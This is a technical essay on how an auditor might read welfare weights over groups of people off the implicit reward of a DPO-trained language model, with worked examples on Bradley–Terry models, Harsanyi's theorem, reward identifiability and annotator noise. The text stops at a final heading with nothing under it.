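# Reading welfare weights off the implicit reward of direct preference optimisation

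## Preference training and welfare weights

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people choosing often disagree, but training produces one model for everybody. Economists use a number called a welfare weight to describe how much each person's interests count in a shared decision like this. In DPO, the trained model and the model from which training started together define an estimate of the reward behind the choices. If that reward is a weighted sum of people's interests, the weights might be recoverable from it.

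### Pairwise choices and the policy

A record of pairwise preference data consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response a person chose. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models, in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking recent sources. The person chose GPT-4's answer, but the label does not record whether they chose it for its accuracy, its caution or its length.

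Annotators often give finer judgements than this, and developers discard part of them. According to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common practice with scores on a scale such as 1 to 5 is to keep only which response was better, so a 5 against a 2 is recorded the same way as a 5 against a 4. Developers also turn rankings into pairs. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. The developers averaged the pairs within each prompt so that prompts with more responses would not contribute more to training. This correction does not equalise the weight of annotators, and in the standard setup it could not, because the dataset that Rafailov and colleagues define records the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, but not who chose.

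Training on these records changes a policy π, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. A language model computes this probability by multiplying the probabilities of the response's successive tokens (words or pieces of words). The probabilities of all responses to one prompt add up to 1, so when training makes some responses more likely, it makes others less likely.

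### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from choices, developers need an assumption that links a choice to a score. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a reward r(x, y), a number that nobody observes directly, and sets the probability that a person chooses y₁ over y₂ at

P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here σ is the logistic function, and the difference inside it is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap enters the formula, so rewards of 1 and 0 predict the same choices as rewards of 101 and 100.

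The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the gap from people's choices. If people chose one response in 73 of 100 comparisons, the estimated gap is about 1. The estimate is the same whether one person wavers and picks that response 73% of the time, or 73 people firmly want it and 27 firmly want the other. These situations are very different for anyone who wants to know whose interests counted.

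### From choices to a trained model

The older form of RLHF has two stages after developers have collected the choices. In the first, they fit an explicit reward model, usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. They adjust the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(reward of the chosen response − reward of the rejected one). For a single pair, the loss is 0.31 if the chosen response's reward is 1 higher than the rejected one's, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower.

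In the second stage they train the policy to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging.

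In an invented case with two possible responses, the rewards are 1 and 0, the reference policy produces each response half the time, and β is 1. Staying at the reference policy scores 0.5. Moving to an 80–20 split in favour of the better response raises the average reward to 0.8 but incurs a penalty of 0.19 for departing from the reference policy, so the score is about 0.61. Always giving the better response scores only 0.31, because the penalty rises to 0.69. With β at 0.1, always giving the better response scores 0.93, compared with 0.78 for the 80–20 split. The rewards are the same in both cases, so how strongly a policy favours a response depends on β as well as on how good people found it.

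Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was fitted to, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Developers have usually carried out the second stage with reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy in small steps.

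DPO trains the policy without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The best policy for the objective above has an exact formula, which one can rearrange to express the reward in terms of the policy. The developer can then fit the policy directly to the choices, using the same kind of logistic loss as the reward model. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. The models in these experiments had at most 6 billion parameters.

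After two-stage training, an auditor studying welfare weights could, with access to the reward model, feed it responses and read off their scores. DPO produces no separate reward model, so the auditor has to compute the reward estimate from the trained policy and the reference policy together. The choice of policies matters because several kinds of training can separate them. Lambert describes preference training as one of three kinds that now follow pre-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Comparing a finished product with its raw base model would mix the effects of all three.

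### Welfare weights and Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose that each person i has a utility u_i, a number for how good an outcome is for that person. A social total then takes the form

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_n u_n,

and w_i is person i's welfare weight. If a response is worth 2 to Ann and costs Bob 3, it lowers the total by 1 when both have a weight of 1. Give Ann a weight of 2 and it raises the total by 1.

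The best-known argument for a sum, rather than another combination, comes from the economist John Harsanyi. His *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) considers preferences among prospects, which are chances of various outcomes. His theorem has three premises. First, each individual's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, so they can be represented by a utility whose average value ranks the prospects. Second, the social preferences satisfy the same axioms. Third, if every individual is indifferent between two prospects, so is society, a condition that economists call Pareto indifference. The conclusion, as Mongin (1994) states it, is that social utility equals a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant.

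Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive a weighted sum of utilities from an example with two people and some fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). An apple has utility a for Ann, and a strawberry has utility s for Bob. Social value is 0 when both get coconuts and 1 when both get bananas. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, or both get coconuts. In another, it decides whether Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, or Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person faces the same odds in both lotteries, so the two must be equally good socially. Let w be the social value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and v the value of the reverse. An apple for Ann with a coconut for Bob is then worth aw, and a strawberry for Bob with a coconut for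 Ann is worth sv. If x is the social value of an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob, the equality of the lotteries requires ½x = ½aw + ½sv, so x = aw + sv.

The proof shows that weights exist but does not determine their size. Harsanyi noted that his postulates allow other considerations to influence people's relative weights, and that ruling out negative weights requires a further postulate. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk rule them out with a stronger Pareto condition, under which a prospect that is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone is better overall.

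The weights also mean nothing until someone fixes the units of utility. Preferences determine neither the zero point nor the scale of a person's utility, so one can double all of Ann's numbers, halve her weight and leave every social judgement unchanged. A claim that Ann counts twice as much as Bob therefore requires a way to compare a unit of her utility with a unit of his. The Bradley–Terry model supplies a unit of a kind. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to each person separately, with that person's utilities in place of the common reward. A person who picks one response over another 95% of the time then has a utility gap of 3 between them, while a person who picks it 73% of the time has a gap of 1. But people may choose consistently because they are careful, not because they have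 more at stake, so this unit is a doubtful measure of how much an outcome matters to someone.

Philosophers and economists dispute the premises as well. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that some critics accept the Pareto condition when outcomes are certain but reject it for risky prospects, and that others reject the expected-utility axioms. They also discuss what the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection, that the utility numbers in the theorem may not measure well-being.

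The reward term in the RLHF objective is an average over responses, so it fits the premise that social preferences take the expected-utility form. But nothing in the procedure imposes Pareto indifference. Whether a reward learnt from pooled choices satisfies it depends on the data and on how well the model fits them. Large failures would leave no welfare weights to find, though small ones may do limited damage. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) proves that if the Pareto conditions hold up to a bounded error, the social utility stays within half of that bound of some weighted sum of individual utilities.

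### Weights on people, weights on considerations, and headcounts

A reward can also be a weighted sum of considerations, such as harmlessness or brevity. Liu and colleagues describe the linear version, which multiplies each feature of the response by a coefficient and adds the results. These coefficients are feature weights, which differ from weights on people. In practice the features are numbers inside the network, 4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and they are not labelled as harmlessness or anything else.

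Feature weights and welfare weights are connected because people differ in the considerations they care about. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, give each person a separate list of feature weights. In the linear model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the social feature weights are the average of those lists, weighted by each person's welfare weight. If Ann puts 3 on harmlessness and 1 on brevity, Bob does the reverse, and each has a welfare weight of one half, the social reward puts 2 on both features. If Ann's welfare weight rises to three quarters, harmlessness gets 2.5 and brevity 1.5. The same shift could occur with equal welfare weights if Ann and Bob changed how much they cared about harmlessness and brevity. A large feature weight on harmlessness therefore doesn't prove that the people who care about harmlessness had larger welfare weights.

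Telling whether a policy gives people equal weight requires knowing how much they stand to gain or lose, as well as how many are on each side. Suppose ten of 100 people speak a minority dialect, and a response benefits each of the other ninety by 1 and harms each of the ten by 1. With equal weights the total is 90 − 10 = 80, so a policy that favours the response has not discounted anyone, even though the ten lose. If the response instead harms each of the ten by 12, the equal-weight total is 90 − 120 = −30, and a policy that still favours it either gives the ten less than equal weight or ignores how much they stand to lose.

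The number of labels a group supplies need not be proportional to its size. The ten dialect speakers might supply 2% of the labels, or none. Dai and Fleisig point out that the evaluators in RLHF may not represent the population, that each sees a small part of the possible responses, and that nothing guarantees which evaluators judge which responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore use separate notation for the welfare weights and for the distribution that determines who answers which training question.

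A label also may not reflect the labeller's own interests. Harsanyi distinguished a person's subjective preferences from their ethical preferences, which are impartial judgements about what is best for everyone. Someone can morally disapprove of an income distribution and still prefer it because they benefit from it. An annotator who rejects an insulting response may dislike it personally or be thinking of the people it insults, and the recorded choice is the same either way.

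### The inverse question

Wojtowicz and colleagues have a planner choose the welfare weights, then find the model that scores best under them. The inverse question is whether one can infer the welfare weights implicit in a trained policy from that policy, its reference policy and β. A full answer would give the ratios between people's or groups' weights, in stated units of utility, and rule out other sets of weights that fit the policy equally well. A parallel question concerns feature weights, such as the rate at which training traded helpfulness against harmlessness. Researchers have studied many of the steps this inference needs, but nobody appears to have published the whole procedure for a deployed model.

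The main reason to read welfare weights off a model is to check for unfair treatment. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite several studies in which RLHF gives minority groups less weight, and a group that suspects this of a particular model has few ways to find out. The developer may not release the preference data, and if it does, the records may not show who made each choice. The probabilities that the trained and reference policies assign to a response are easier to obtain, at least where the developer has published both models. A developer that meant to give every group of users equal weight might also want to check whether the finished policy does so before releasing it.

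## From a trained policy back to a reward and to weights

To read welfare weights off a model, an auditor first computes the reward estimate, using the formula from the derivation of DPO, and then finds weights on people's utilities that would produce it. The auditor can find these weights by solving linear equations, provided that they know what each response was worth to each group.

### The optimal policy

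For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is the average, over the policy's own responses, of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

Rafailov and colleagues follow earlier work in showing that one policy maximises this average:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β), which grows with the response's reward. These products do not generally add up to 1, so the formula divides them by their total, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), called the partition function.

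To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this expression for the reward turns the objective into

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximiser.

In the invented case with rewards of 1 and 0, an even reference policy and a β of 1, the formula gives the better response a probability of e/(e + 1), or about 73%. This policy scores 0.62, slightly higher than the 80–20 split, which scores 0.61. With β at 0.1, the better response has a probability of more than 99.99%.

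Developers cannot compute π* directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token responses. DPO avoids the sum by using the formula in reverse, to express the reward in terms of the policy.

### The DPO loss

In the expression for the reward, β log Z(x) depends on the prompt but not on the response. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so this term cancels:

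r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)).

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute. The developer replaces π* with the policy in training and fits it to the choices. For a pair in which someone chose y_w and rejected y_l, the loss is

−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

This is the loss for an explicit reward model, with the implicit reward β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) in place of the model's score. The substitution does not narrow the range of rewards that training can fit. Rafailov and colleagues prove that for any set of reward gaps, there is a policy that reproduces them, provided the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero.

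Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so every implicit reward is 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen). This factor is 0.95 if the rejected response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the chosen one's, and 0.05 if it is 3 lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the factor could make the model degenerate. They describe the factor as a weight, but it applies to training pairs and is unrelated to welfare weights, since one person's labels can have a factor of 0.95 on one pair and 0.05 on another.

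The same factor determines where training settles. Suppose 73 of 100 labels favour A over B, and the implicit reward gap between A and B has reached 1. Each label for A pushes the gap up with a factor of 0.27, and each label for B pushes it down with a factor of 0.73. The total pushes in each direction are equal, so the gap stays at 1, the value the Bradley–Terry model assigns to a 73% choice rate.

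### Recovering known rewards

An invented example illustrates the inversion. The reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and β is 0.5.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| True reward | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| exp(reward/β) | 7.389 | 1 | 0.135 |
| Reference probability × exp(reward/β) | 3.695 | 0.300 | 0.027 |
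| Optimal policy's probability | 0.919 | 0.075 | 0.007 |
| Implicit reward | 0.304 | −0.696 | −1.696 |

The products in the fourth row add up to 4.022, and dividing each by this total gives the optimal policy. An auditor who sees only the two sets of probabilities and β can calculate the implicit reward. For A, it is 0.5 × log(0.919/0.5) = 0.304.

Each implicit reward is lower than the true one by the same amount, β log Z(x) = 0.696, so the gaps between A and B and between B and C are both still 1. B's implicit reward is negative because training lowered B's probability from 30% to 7.5%. This doesn't mean that people thought B was bad, since its true reward is 0 and it lost probability only because A was better.

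With a real language model, the auditor runs the prompt and the response through both models, adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens under each, and multiplies the difference by β. Suppose a response has a log-probability of −120 under the trained policy and −124 under the reference policy. With a β of 0.1, its implicit reward is 0.4. Another response to the same prompt has a log-probability of −95 under both, so its implicit reward is 0. The trained policy is still e²⁵ times more likely to produce the second response, but training raised the probability of only the first.

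The code that Rafailov and colleagues published already returns these numbers along with the loss. Lambert notes that developers only log them, to check that the gap between chosen and rejected responses widens. He lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant.

The calculation also works on pairs of models that have nothing to do with preference training. An auditor could compare two unrelated chatbots and obtain a "reward" for every response. This is because substituting r = β log(π/π_ref) into the formula for the optimal policy gives π itself, whatever π is, so every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. How that reward relates to people's choices depends on how the developer trained the model.

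### From reward gaps to welfare weights

Now suppose the auditor knows the utilities that two groups of people assign to three responses. Group 1 values A, B and C at 2, 0 and 1. Group 2 values them at 0, 2 and 1.5. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, and β is 0.1. The trained policy gives A and C about 49.5% each and B about 0.9%.

Because the reference probabilities are equal, the reward gap between A and B is 0.1 × log(0.495/0.009), or about 0.4. The gap between C and B is also 0.4. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two groups' utilities, each gap must equal the weighted sum of the differences in utility:

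A against B: 2w₁ − 2w₂ = 0.4

C against B: w₁ − 0.5w₂ = 0.4

Dividing the A–B equation by 2 gives w₁ = w₂ + 0.2. Putting this into the C–B equation gives 0.5w₂ + 0.2 = 0.4, so w₂ is 0.4 and w₁ is 0.6. A unit of utility for group 1 raised the reward one and a half times as much as a unit for group 2. The weights add up to 1 only because of the numbers in the example. If both gaps were twice as large, the weights would be 1.2 and 0.8, in the same ratio.

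The auditor needs at least as many independent comparisons as there are groups. If C were worth 1 to group 2 as well as to group 1, the C–B comparison would give only w₁ − w₂, which the A–B comparison already determines. The auditor would know that group 1's weight was 0.2 higher than group 2's, but could not tell whether the weights were 0.6 and 0.4 or 1.2 and 1.0.

Two independent equations with two unknowns always have a solution, so a perfect fit here is no evidence that the reward is a weighted sum. If the gap between C and B were −0.4 and the A–B gap were unchanged, the weights would be −1 and −1.2, and making both groups better off would lower the reward. A further response can test the weights. If D is worth 1 to each group, its reward should be 0.2 higher than B's under the weights 0.6 and 0.4. A measured gap of 0.5 would mean that no pair of weights fits all three comparisons. With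 many responses and some noise, the auditor would choose the weights that fit best, usually by least squares, and check how large the remaining errors are.

The closest published work on this step, *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024), studies how to infer a human policymaker's priorities from past decisions, such as those of US health officials during the Covid-19 pandemic. The method assumes that the utility of every option to every person is known. It also needs either the policymaker's numerical rating of how good each option is for society or a record of which of two options the policymaker preferred. DPO's implicit reward falls between ratings and comparisons, since it gives the difference in reward between two responses but not the reward of either.

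Pardeshi and colleagues also allow for more than weighted sums. They use the weighted power mean,

M = (w₁u₁ᵖ + … + w_d u_dᵖ)^(1/p),

where the weights add up to 1 and p is a further number to be estimated. With p = 1 this is the weighted sum. As p falls towards minus infinity, the mean approaches the utility of whoever is worst off, and the weights stop mattering. The difference is large even in the small example above. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A and C are equally good, each with a total of 1.2. Judged by the worse-off group alone, A scores 0 and C scores 1. An auditor who assumes a weighted sum when the reward actually gives priority to the worse-off could therefore report an extra weight for whichever group happened to be worse off in the comparisons.

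To test the method, Pardeshi and colleagues used utilities for 18 people involved in a food-donation service in the United States, among them donors, volunteers and staff. Earlier researchers had estimated these utilities from eight features, such as travel time and local poverty rates. Pardeshi and colleagues picked a value of p and a random set of weights, used them to generate noisy judgements, and tried to recover both from those judgements. The estimated weights came closer to the true ones as the number of judgements grew and the noise fell. The estimates of p varied more when the input was choices between options.

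This is encouraging for the step from reward to weights, but the experiment used utilities that were correct by construction and judgements generated by a power mean. The paper's mathematical guarantees also concern how well the fitted function predicts judgements, and different weights can sometimes give nearly the same predictions. When the weights are unknown, the guarantees require a number of examples that grows roughly as d log d, where d is the number of people. Pardeshi and colleagues warn that a national population could require too much computation, so an auditor would probably have to work with a limited number of groups.

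### Feature weights by regression

An auditor can estimate feature weights in the same way, with scores for considerations in place of utilities. If the reward is linear in the features, each reward gap equals

a₁ × (difference in feature 1) + a₂ × (difference in feature 2) + …,

and a regression of the gaps on the differences estimates the coefficients. The prompt-only term cancels within each pair, so the auditor can combine pairs from many prompts.

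Suppose someone has scored pairs of responses for harmlessness and brevity. In one pair, the first response is one point more harmless and equally brief, and the reward gap is 2.1. In another, it is one point briefer and equally harmless, and the gap is 0.9. In a third, it is one point better on both, and the gap is 3.3. No two weights fit all three gaps exactly. Least squares gives 2.2 for harmlessness and 1.0 for brevity, with an error of 0.1 on each pair. On these estimates, one point of harmlessness adds as much to the trained policy's implicit reward as 2.2 points of brevity.

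The result depends on which features the auditor includes. If the more harmless responses were also more polite, and nobody scored politeness, the coefficient on harmlessness would include some of the effect of politeness. A different scale for harmlessness would change the coefficient as well.

An auditor can also derive welfare weights from feature weights, given separate data on what each person cares about. In the earlier example with Ann and Bob, the social reward put a weight of 2.5 on harmlessness and 1.5 on brevity. Using Ann's and Bob's own feature weights as coefficients, the auditor can solve 3w₁ + w₂ = 2.5 and w₁ + 3w₂ = 1.5 to get a welfare weight of 0.75 for Ann and 0.25 for Bob. The auditor doesn't need to find out what every response was worth to both of them, but does need a good estimate of each person's own feature weights.

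### The premises of the inference

The full inference to welfare weights rests on seven premises. Premises 1 to 5 connect the two models to the reward behind people's choices, and premises 6 and 7 connect that reward to weights.

1. A single Bradley–Terry reward explains the choices. This premise allows the auditor to interpret the frequency of a choice as the size of a reward gap, and to use the same gap for everyone who supplied labels.

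2. The policy class is flexible enough to contain the optimal policy. The formula for π* comes from maximising over all possible policies, whereas a network of a given size can represent only some of them. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, call this flexibility a key assumption of the derivation. It means that training can give each response the probability that its reward requires without disturbing the responses to other prompts.

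3. Training reaches that optimum. If a developer stops when the gap for a 73% choice rate is only 0.5, the auditor will read 0.5 instead of 1 (and a unanimous choice has no finite optimum to reach). Other limits on training matter too. In a small simulation with three responses, Hu and colleagues trained one policy with DPO and another directly on the true reward. The two were almost identical until the researchers added the same weight-decay penalty (a penalty on large parameters) to both, and they moved further apart as the penalty grew.

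4. The choices cover the responses that the auditor examines. The DPO loss depends on ratios within the compared pairs. As Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out, multiplying both probabilities in a pair by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. A policy could halve the probabilities of A and B from 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.1, and give the remaining 0.3 to responses that nobody had judged. Their implicit rewards would rise with no choice to justify it. Coverage ensures that the gaps the auditor uses come from people's choices.

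5. The auditor knows β and the reference policy. The reference policy shows how far training moved each response, and β converts that movement into units of reward. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries, so a difference of 4 between two log-ratios would be a reward gap of 0.4 in one case and 2 in the other.

6. The auditor knows the groups' utilities in comparable units. The utilities supply the coefficients in the equations for the weights, such as the 2 and −2 in the A–B comparison. Without comparable units, the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4 would mean nothing.

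7. The reward really is a weighted sum of those utilities. This premise gives the equations their form. It does not follow from the use of many people's choices: according to *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), learning a reward from pooled preferences is equivalent to a Borda count, which adds up how many alternatives each response beats in each person's ranking.

If all seven premises hold and there are enough independent comparisons, solving the equations gives the welfare weights in the reward.

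These weights describe how the reward treats each group, even if nobody from the group supplied a label. Lambert reports that most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods now contain judgements by a frontier model instead of people. He adds that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took the chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. An auditor might still find weights that fit the rewards of such a model. Those weights would show which groups benefited from the training, but not that anyone had counted one group's choices more heavily than another's.

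## What reward gaps leave undetermined

The equations for welfare weights combine reward gaps with people's utilities. Choices between responses do not determine the constant added to the reward for each prompt or the unit of the reward gaps. Preferences also do not determine the unit of each person's utility. The constants have little effect on an estimate of the weights in a sum of utilities. The units matter far more, because changing them can reverse a finding about which group training favoured.

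### The constant for each prompt

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions r and r′ equivalent if r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x) for some function f. The difference between them can depend on the prompt x but not on the response y. A reward function and all those equivalent to it form a reward equivalence class.

The DPO paper's first lemma is that all rewards in a class predict the same choices, since f(x) cancels in every reward gap. The second is that they all lead to the same optimal policy. That policy gives each response y the probability π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) divided by the total Z(x). Adding f(x) to every reward multiplies both the product and the total by exp(f(x)/β), so the probabilities do not change.

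Theorem 1 of the same paper is the result that DPO can fit any set of reward gaps. In terms of classes, it means that each class contains an implicit reward, namely the member for which

Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) = 1.

Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies this sum by exp(c/β), so only one member of the class satisfies the condition for a given prompt.

Developers of earlier RLHF systems often chose a different member, shifting the rewards so that each prompt's average was zero. This reduced the reward function's variance. We can apply both conventions to the earlier example with responses A, B and C, taking the average over the reference policy's responses.

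| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Reward with an average of zero | 0.7 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.304 | −0.696 | −1.696 |

The three rows describe the same preferences. The zero average makes training steadier, and DPO's condition makes the policy's probabilities add up to 1. Neither convention uses information about how well off people are.

DPO's convention can also mislead an auditor who averages implicit rewards. Over the trained policy's own responses, the average implicit reward equals β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, which is never negative. In the example, the average is 0.22. If the auditor computed it separately for each group's prompts, it would be positive for every group where training had changed the policy's responses to their prompts, even a group that training had made worse off.

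Because of the constants, implicit rewards also can't show who is better off when people ask different questions. Suppose the two possible answers to Ann's question are worth 1 and 0 to her, and the two possible answers to Bob's are worth 10 and 9 to him, on a scale that allows comparison. With an even reference policy and a β of 1, training on either person's utilities gives an implicit reward of 0.38 for the better answer and −0.62 for the worse one, even though Bob is better off with his worse answer than Ann is with her better one.

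Regression on features does not solve this problem. As Liu and colleagues point out for the linear reward model, pairwise choices identify only the combinations of coefficients that affect reward differences. Whether a person wrote the prompt in a minority dialect is a feature of the prompt, so it has the same value for both responses and cancels out of the gap. Subtracting 5 points from the reward of every response to a dialect speaker would leave the choices and the policy unchanged.

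How much this matters depends on the ethical theory the auditor has in mind. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes comparing people's utility levels from comparing their gains and losses. A utilitarian sum needs only the gains and losses to be comparable, because a shift in someone's zero point changes every total by the same amount. John Rawls's maximin principle, which judges a society by its worst-off members, needs comparable levels. The missing constants therefore do not prevent an auditor from estimating the weights in a sum, but an auditor who wants to know whether a policy protects the worst-off needs another source to identify them.

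### Ambiguity and its uses

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether such gaps in knowledge matter. A use passes if all the rewards that would produce the same data give the same answer for it. Training a policy passes because, by the second lemma, every reward in the equivalence class leads to the same optimal policy, but comparing Ann's level with Bob's fails. A cleverer calculation cannot help, because anything computed from an object that leaves the reward ambiguous leaves it at least as ambiguous.

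Different data can leave less undetermined. Skalse and colleagues study sequential decision problems in which people compare trajectories, or sequences of states and actions. If people also compare trajectories with different starting points, one constant shared by all the starting points remains undetermined, instead of a separate constant for each. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to ask annotators whether it is better for Ann to get response A or for Bob to get response C. DPO data doesn't include such comparisons, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

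In Harsanyi's account, a judge comparing different people's positions estimates an "extended utility function", which gives the utility of a person's position from the resources available there and that person's psychological characteristics. Harsanyi accepts that people know little about this function's true form and will make significant errors, especially about those whose cultural and social background differs from their own. Comparisons across prompts could therefore fill in the constants, but only with the annotators' opinions of how other people's lives are going.

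### Choice noise as the unit of reward

Choices reveal the size of a reward gap only because people are inconsistent. If everyone always picked the response with the higher reward, the data would show the order of the responses but almost nothing about the distances between them. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons can therefore carry more information than noiseless ones, if the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model and its scale is known. They stress that many other kinds of noise lack this property.

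Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the scale of the noise explicitly. With a noise scale q, the probability of choosing y₁ over y₂ is

σ((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/q).

A reward gap of 3 with a noise scale q of 3 gives the same 73% choice probability as a gap of 1 with a q of 1. Ordinary DPO sets q to 1 everywhere, so its rewards are in units of choice noise. If everyone had the same noise scale on every prompt, setting q to the wrong value would multiply all the welfare weights by the same factor and leave their ratios intact. But Khorasani and colleagues let q vary between prompts, on the grounds that some tasks are less clear than others. A gap of 0.5 on a confusing medical question may then represent more benefit than the same gap on a simple one, and the people who ask the two kinds of question may belong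 to different groups.

Differences in how noisily people label cause a similar problem. Suppose two groups would each gain 3 if the model gave response A instead of B. The first group has a noise scale of 1, but the second labels in a hurry and has a noise scale of 3. An auditor who estimates each group's utilities from its own choices, with q set to 1, finds a gap of 3 for the first group and 1 for the second, so the second group appears to care a third as much.

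Understating group 2's utilities makes its welfare weight look too large. If the reward gives each group a weight of 0.5, the auditor needs a weight of 1.5 on group 2's understated utilities to account for the same reward, and would report that training favoured group 2 by three to one. A developer who used the same estimates to build an equal-weight total would give group 2 a third of the intended influence.

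Annotators seem to differ in how inconsistent they are, in ways that affect results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two datasets of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's classification of harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If inconsistency were random error spread evenly across annotators, removing the least consistent ones should not shift the averages so far. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, which they distinguish from a "non-attitude", an answer from someone with no opinion. They recommend repeating and rewording questions to tell the two apart, but DPO datasets seldom include repeated questions.

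Some statistical methods estimate a separate noise level for each annotator. In one version, which is one of the baselines in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), annotator u chooses item i over item j with probability σ(γ_u(s_i − s_j)). The scores s are common to all annotators, and γ_u measures how reliable annotator u is. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) makes the noise scale depend on information about the person giving the feedback. These models can treat a low γ_u as unreliability because they assume that everyone is judging the same underlying quality. If people's interests differ, a low γ_u in the same formula could equally mean that the outcome matters less to that person.

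In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), reward weights w and a noise level τ affect choice probabilities only through the ratio w/τ. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 makes w and τ separately recoverable, provided that the comparisons vary enough. Suppose Ann's estimated ratios for harmlessness and brevity are 6 and 2, and Bob's are 3 and 1. Under the constraint, both have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and Bob's choices are twice as noisy. Without it, Bob's choices might be just as noisy as Ann's, and he might care half as much about both considerations. The constraint rules out this second explanation by definition, whatever choices Ann and Bob make.

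### Evidence about the strength of preferences

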